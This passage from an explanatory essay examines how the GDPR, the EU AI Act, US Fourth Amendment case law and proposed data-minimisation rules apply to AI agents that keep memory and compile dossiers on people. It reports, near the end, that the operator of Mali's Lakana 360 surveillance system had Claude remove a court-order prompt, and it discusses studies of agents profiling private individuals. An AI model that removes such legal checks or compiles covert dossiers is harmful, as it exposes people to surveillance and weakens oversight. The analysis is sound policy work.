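|---|---|---|
| **Purpose limitation:** collect data for specified purposes and don't reuse it for incompatible ones | The provider must explain what the memory is for and can't freely reuse it | "Assessing a loan" is specific enough; "learning about her" is not |
| **Data minimisation:** use only what the purpose requires | Planning meals requires her allergy, not her divorce | The loan requires her income, not her train home |
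| **Storage limitation:** keep identifiable data no longer than necessary | Old notes need a reason to stay | The file should go once the lender no longer needs it for the loan or a dispute |
| **Erasure:** delete data on request, with exceptions | She can ask the provider | She can ask the lender if she knows about the file |
| **Automated decisions:** limits on decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone | Seldom relevant to a recipe | Software alone can't normally reject her |
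| **Household exemption:** no GDPR duties for purely personal activity | Covers her own use, not the provider's | Does not apply to a business |

Purpose limitation is hard to apply to AI assistants. New America argues that agents combine data while carrying out a user's request, which makes it almost impossible to define every purpose beforehand. One request can also trigger actions in dozens of services that the user never sees, so agreeing to the first step means little. A provider that defines the purpose as "remembering things for later" could justify keeping nearly anything.

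The law is clearer about the lender. An organisation that obtains data about a person from another source generally has to tell that person within a month. If every organisation obeyed this rule, most commercial dossiers would no longer be secret. There are exceptions, for example when informing people would take disproportionate effort.

In 2022 the EU's highest court held that information from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation gets the same strong protection as a direct statement of it. By that reasoning, an appointment and a booking code that together reveal counselling could be health data. The court also ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A company may therefore be unable to avoid the rule on automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the agent recommends.

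Erasure should cover every copy that still identifies the person, including the summaries and embeddings that memory systems often fail to delete. The law has exceptions, including for legal claims and freedom of expression. A friend whom Velling mentions to her assistant has the same right to erasure from the provider, but wouldn't know to use it, and the provider might struggle to find the notes about them.

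A former partner who keeps a private file on Velling is a harder case. The household exemption is meant for things like address books and family letters. In 2014 the court refused to apply it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. An agent that checks someone's accounts every morning gathers information from further outside the home than that camera did, but the comparison is arguable. Stalking and harassment laws are often more useful to the victim, and they don't depend on whether the exemption applies.

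Regulators have begun to consider agents specifically. In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a British version of the GDPR, published a report on agentic AI. The risks it lists include defining the purposes for using data too broadly, using more data than a task needs, and concentrating personal information in assistants. The report presents early thinking rather than formal guidance, so it doesn't give companies a precise test for how long an agent may remember something.

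Enforcement is difficult when the operator is abroad. The GDPR can apply to companies outside the EU that monitor people inside it. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American face-search company, about €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it.

### The AI Act's bans

The GDPR regulates personal data, and the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Three of these bans, which have applied since February 2025, are relevant to keeping files on people. OpenAI restates them for customers on a help page.

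The first concerns social scoring, which means rating people over a period of time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. Persistent memory makes it easy to track people for that long. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or takes place in an unrelated setting. An insurer might break the ban by having an agent follow customers' political arguments online for a year and raising premiums for those who argue most angrily. The condition about unrelated settings resembles contextual integrity. Compiling a file without using it against anyone is not social scoring.

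Using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime is illegal if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. But police may use AI to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts connected to a crime. A police force could therefore argue that its system is legal because the person's file also contains, for example, a witness statement.

The ban on face scraping covers databases built or expanded through untargeted collection of images from the internet or security cameras. It would cover a service that gathers everyone's photographs. An agent that looks for photographs of one named person collects them in a targeted way, so collecting the photographs in Paleka and colleagues' dossiers would probably not break the ban.

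None of the bans applies to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an agency or a private contractor runs them. If the police use the same system to fight ordinary crime, the exclusion no longer covers it. The GDPR doesn't cover national security either, and a separate EU directive governs data that police process to fight crime. An intelligence agency in the EU may still have to answer to national courts and the European Court of Human Rights, but people who never learn that the agency has a file on them will find it hard to bring a case.

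### Carpenter and the mosaic theory

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, is the main limit on government surveillance in the United States. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained a suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, or about 100 a day. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining them was a search, for which police generally need a warrant.

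Under the older third-party doctrine, people usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. The majority declined to extend that doctrine to long-term location records. It stressed that the records revealed a great deal and let police look back at the movements of someone who had not been a suspect at the time. Lakana 360, the surveillance system in Mali, also allows users to look back at people's movements, across a large part of a country.

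The decision fits the mosaic theory, under which courts consider what many small observations reveal together. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to stored surveillance. Baltimore's police had used planes to film most of the city during the day and kept the images for at least 45 days. People appeared only as dots, but the court found the programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment because police could use the stored images to reconstruct someone's movements.

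The legal scholar Orin Kerr has objected that the mosaic theory gives police no clear limit. If they can track someone for one day without a warrant but not for 127, they need to know on which day they must get one. Dossiers make the problem worse. A court would have to decide how many facts, and of what kinds, make a mosaic, when an agent might need only three to work out which train Velling takes home.

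*Carpenter* also has a limited reach. The majority called its decision narrow, and the case concerned records that people produce simply by carrying a phone. Posts that someone chose to publish are a much weaker basis for a claim to privacy, even if an agent combines thousands of them. An assistant's memory falls between the two, since users type the information themselves but it may reveal more about them than their location would. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, not a company or a former partner.

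### Buying data instead of demanding it

A government agency that would need a warrant to demand location records may try to buy similar records from a data broker. The legal argument is that a purchase isn't a search, because anyone could buy the same data. US intelligence officials acknowledged in a report released in 2023 that their agencies buy a great deal of commercial data and that it can reveal sensitive details about almost anyone.

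Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, as saying that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this", but argues that the government has repeatedly stretched the law to cover mass surveillance. If Mulligan were clearly right, the contract would probably not have needed the added language about purchased data.

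The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

Private profiling faces even fewer limits, because the United States has no general federal privacy law. The health privacy law HIPAA binds doctors and insurers, but ordinarily not a chatbot company whose user describes an illness. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates reports that companies sell for decisions about credit, jobs or housing, so it could cover some dossiers but not one that a stranger compiles out of curiosity. About 20 states have broader privacy laws, but these mostly apply to businesses above a certain size and exempt publicly available information, which the profiling agents mainly use.

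### Limiting what agents may collect

In *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, Frischmann and Schneier (2026) propose a rule for this gap, under which AI companies could collect and use only data strictly necessary for a task the user has specified and authorised. Exceptions would require "demonstrably informed consent", which a few clicks on a notice would not provide.

Frischmann and Schneier argue that agents are more dangerous to privacy than earlier software because they persist over time, work unsupervised and pass tasks to other agents. A limit on data would also limit what an agent can do on its own initiative, and hackers can't steal data that a company doesn't have. Frischmann and Schneier point out that law firms, hospitals and banks already insist on such protections, whereas companies encourage consumers to give a personal agent access to everything. They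 don't expect the market to correct this, since companies profit from collecting more.

One objection is that memory is useful because nobody knows in advance what will matter. If someone mentions a peanut allergy in a chat about travel, the agent may not strictly need to store it for that chat, but doing so may prevent a dangerous dinner recommendation a month later. Users could authorise remembering as a separate task, but that brings back the choice between blanket permissions and constant requests for approval. Separate permissions for subjects such as health and work might be a tolerable compromise.

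The proposal also does little for people outside the conversation. If a user asks an agent to find out everything about Nora Velling, the user has specified and authorised the task, and collecting everything about her is strictly necessary for it. Minimisation protects Velling only if the law also requires the task to be legitimate, as the GDPR does.

### Limiting the compiling of dossiers

Paleka and colleagues' dossier study gives an argument for that second kind of rule. If agents remove practical obscurity, a legal limit would have to replace it. A law that followed the mosaic theory and the 2014 ruling against Google, both of which the study cites, could restrict compiling a detailed file on a private person without a legitimate reason, even if every fact in it is public.

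Such a law could also stop useful work. Journalists compile files on officials who would never consent, and human rights groups identify soldiers from public photographs. Employers, adoptees looking for their birth parents and people vetting a date they met online all have reasons to search for someone. In the United States, the law would also face a First Amendment challenge, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that creating and sharing information counts as speech.

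A general exemption for journalism requires deciding who is a journalist. The GDPR leaves much of that decision to national law, so the same investigation may have different protection in two member states. Anthropic's policy allows journalism unless it serves a prohibited purpose, so it depends on the purpose of the work instead of the person's profession. This is more flexible, but people can misrepresent the purpose, as when a stalker claims to be a reporter or a government accuses a reporter of stalking.

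Lawmakers could instead set limits by scale. For example, a rule might apply to anyone who compiles files on more than 100 private individuals in a year. It wouldn't apply to a reporter investigating one minister, but it would address the change agents have affected most, which is how easy it is to profile everyone who signed a petition. Newspapers would still need an exemption because they also investigate leaks that name thousands of people. The rule wouldn't help someone whose former partner keeps a single file on them, so stalking law would remain their main protection.

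Any rule about compiling dossiers is hard to enforce, because a dossier can sit on a private computer without anyone else knowing. An operator who uses an open-weight model doesn't leave a trace with a provider either. Data brokers are easier to regulate because they need to advertise, and California already requires them to register and to delete people's records when asked through a single state website. Restricting their sales would make some dossiers less detailed, whoever compiles them. It wouldn't affect what people publish about themselves, which gave the profiling agents much of what they found.

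### When the state authorises the surveillance

Most of these rules depend on a government enforcing them against someone else. In the Chinese and Iranian cases, state agencies apparently did the surveillance themselves. Privacy law does little to protect a petitioner if the police who would enforce it are compiling the file on them. Mali's law requires a court order for some phone records, but the operator of Lakana 360 had Claude remove the prompt for that order.

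In such countries, a provider's policy may be stricter than any rule the authorities would enforce, and a contract that allowed every lawful use would offer dissidents almost no protection. But the policy binds only operators who depend on the provider, so it doesn't bind a state that can run its own models.

In democracies, the problem is who should set the limits on government surveillance. OpenAI accepts in its principles that it is "not elected" and should not replace public oversight. The Pentagon can fairly object to a company's veto over lawful government work, particularly since the company could change its mind. Anthropic can reply that refusing to sell a service isn't the same as governing, and that the law on purchased data was written when nobody could read it all. A statute requiring the government to get a warrant before buying such data would settle much of this dispute for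 Americans without leaving the decision to a supplier. It probably wouldn't protect foreigners abroad, who are also largely outside the Fourth Amendment and OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance.
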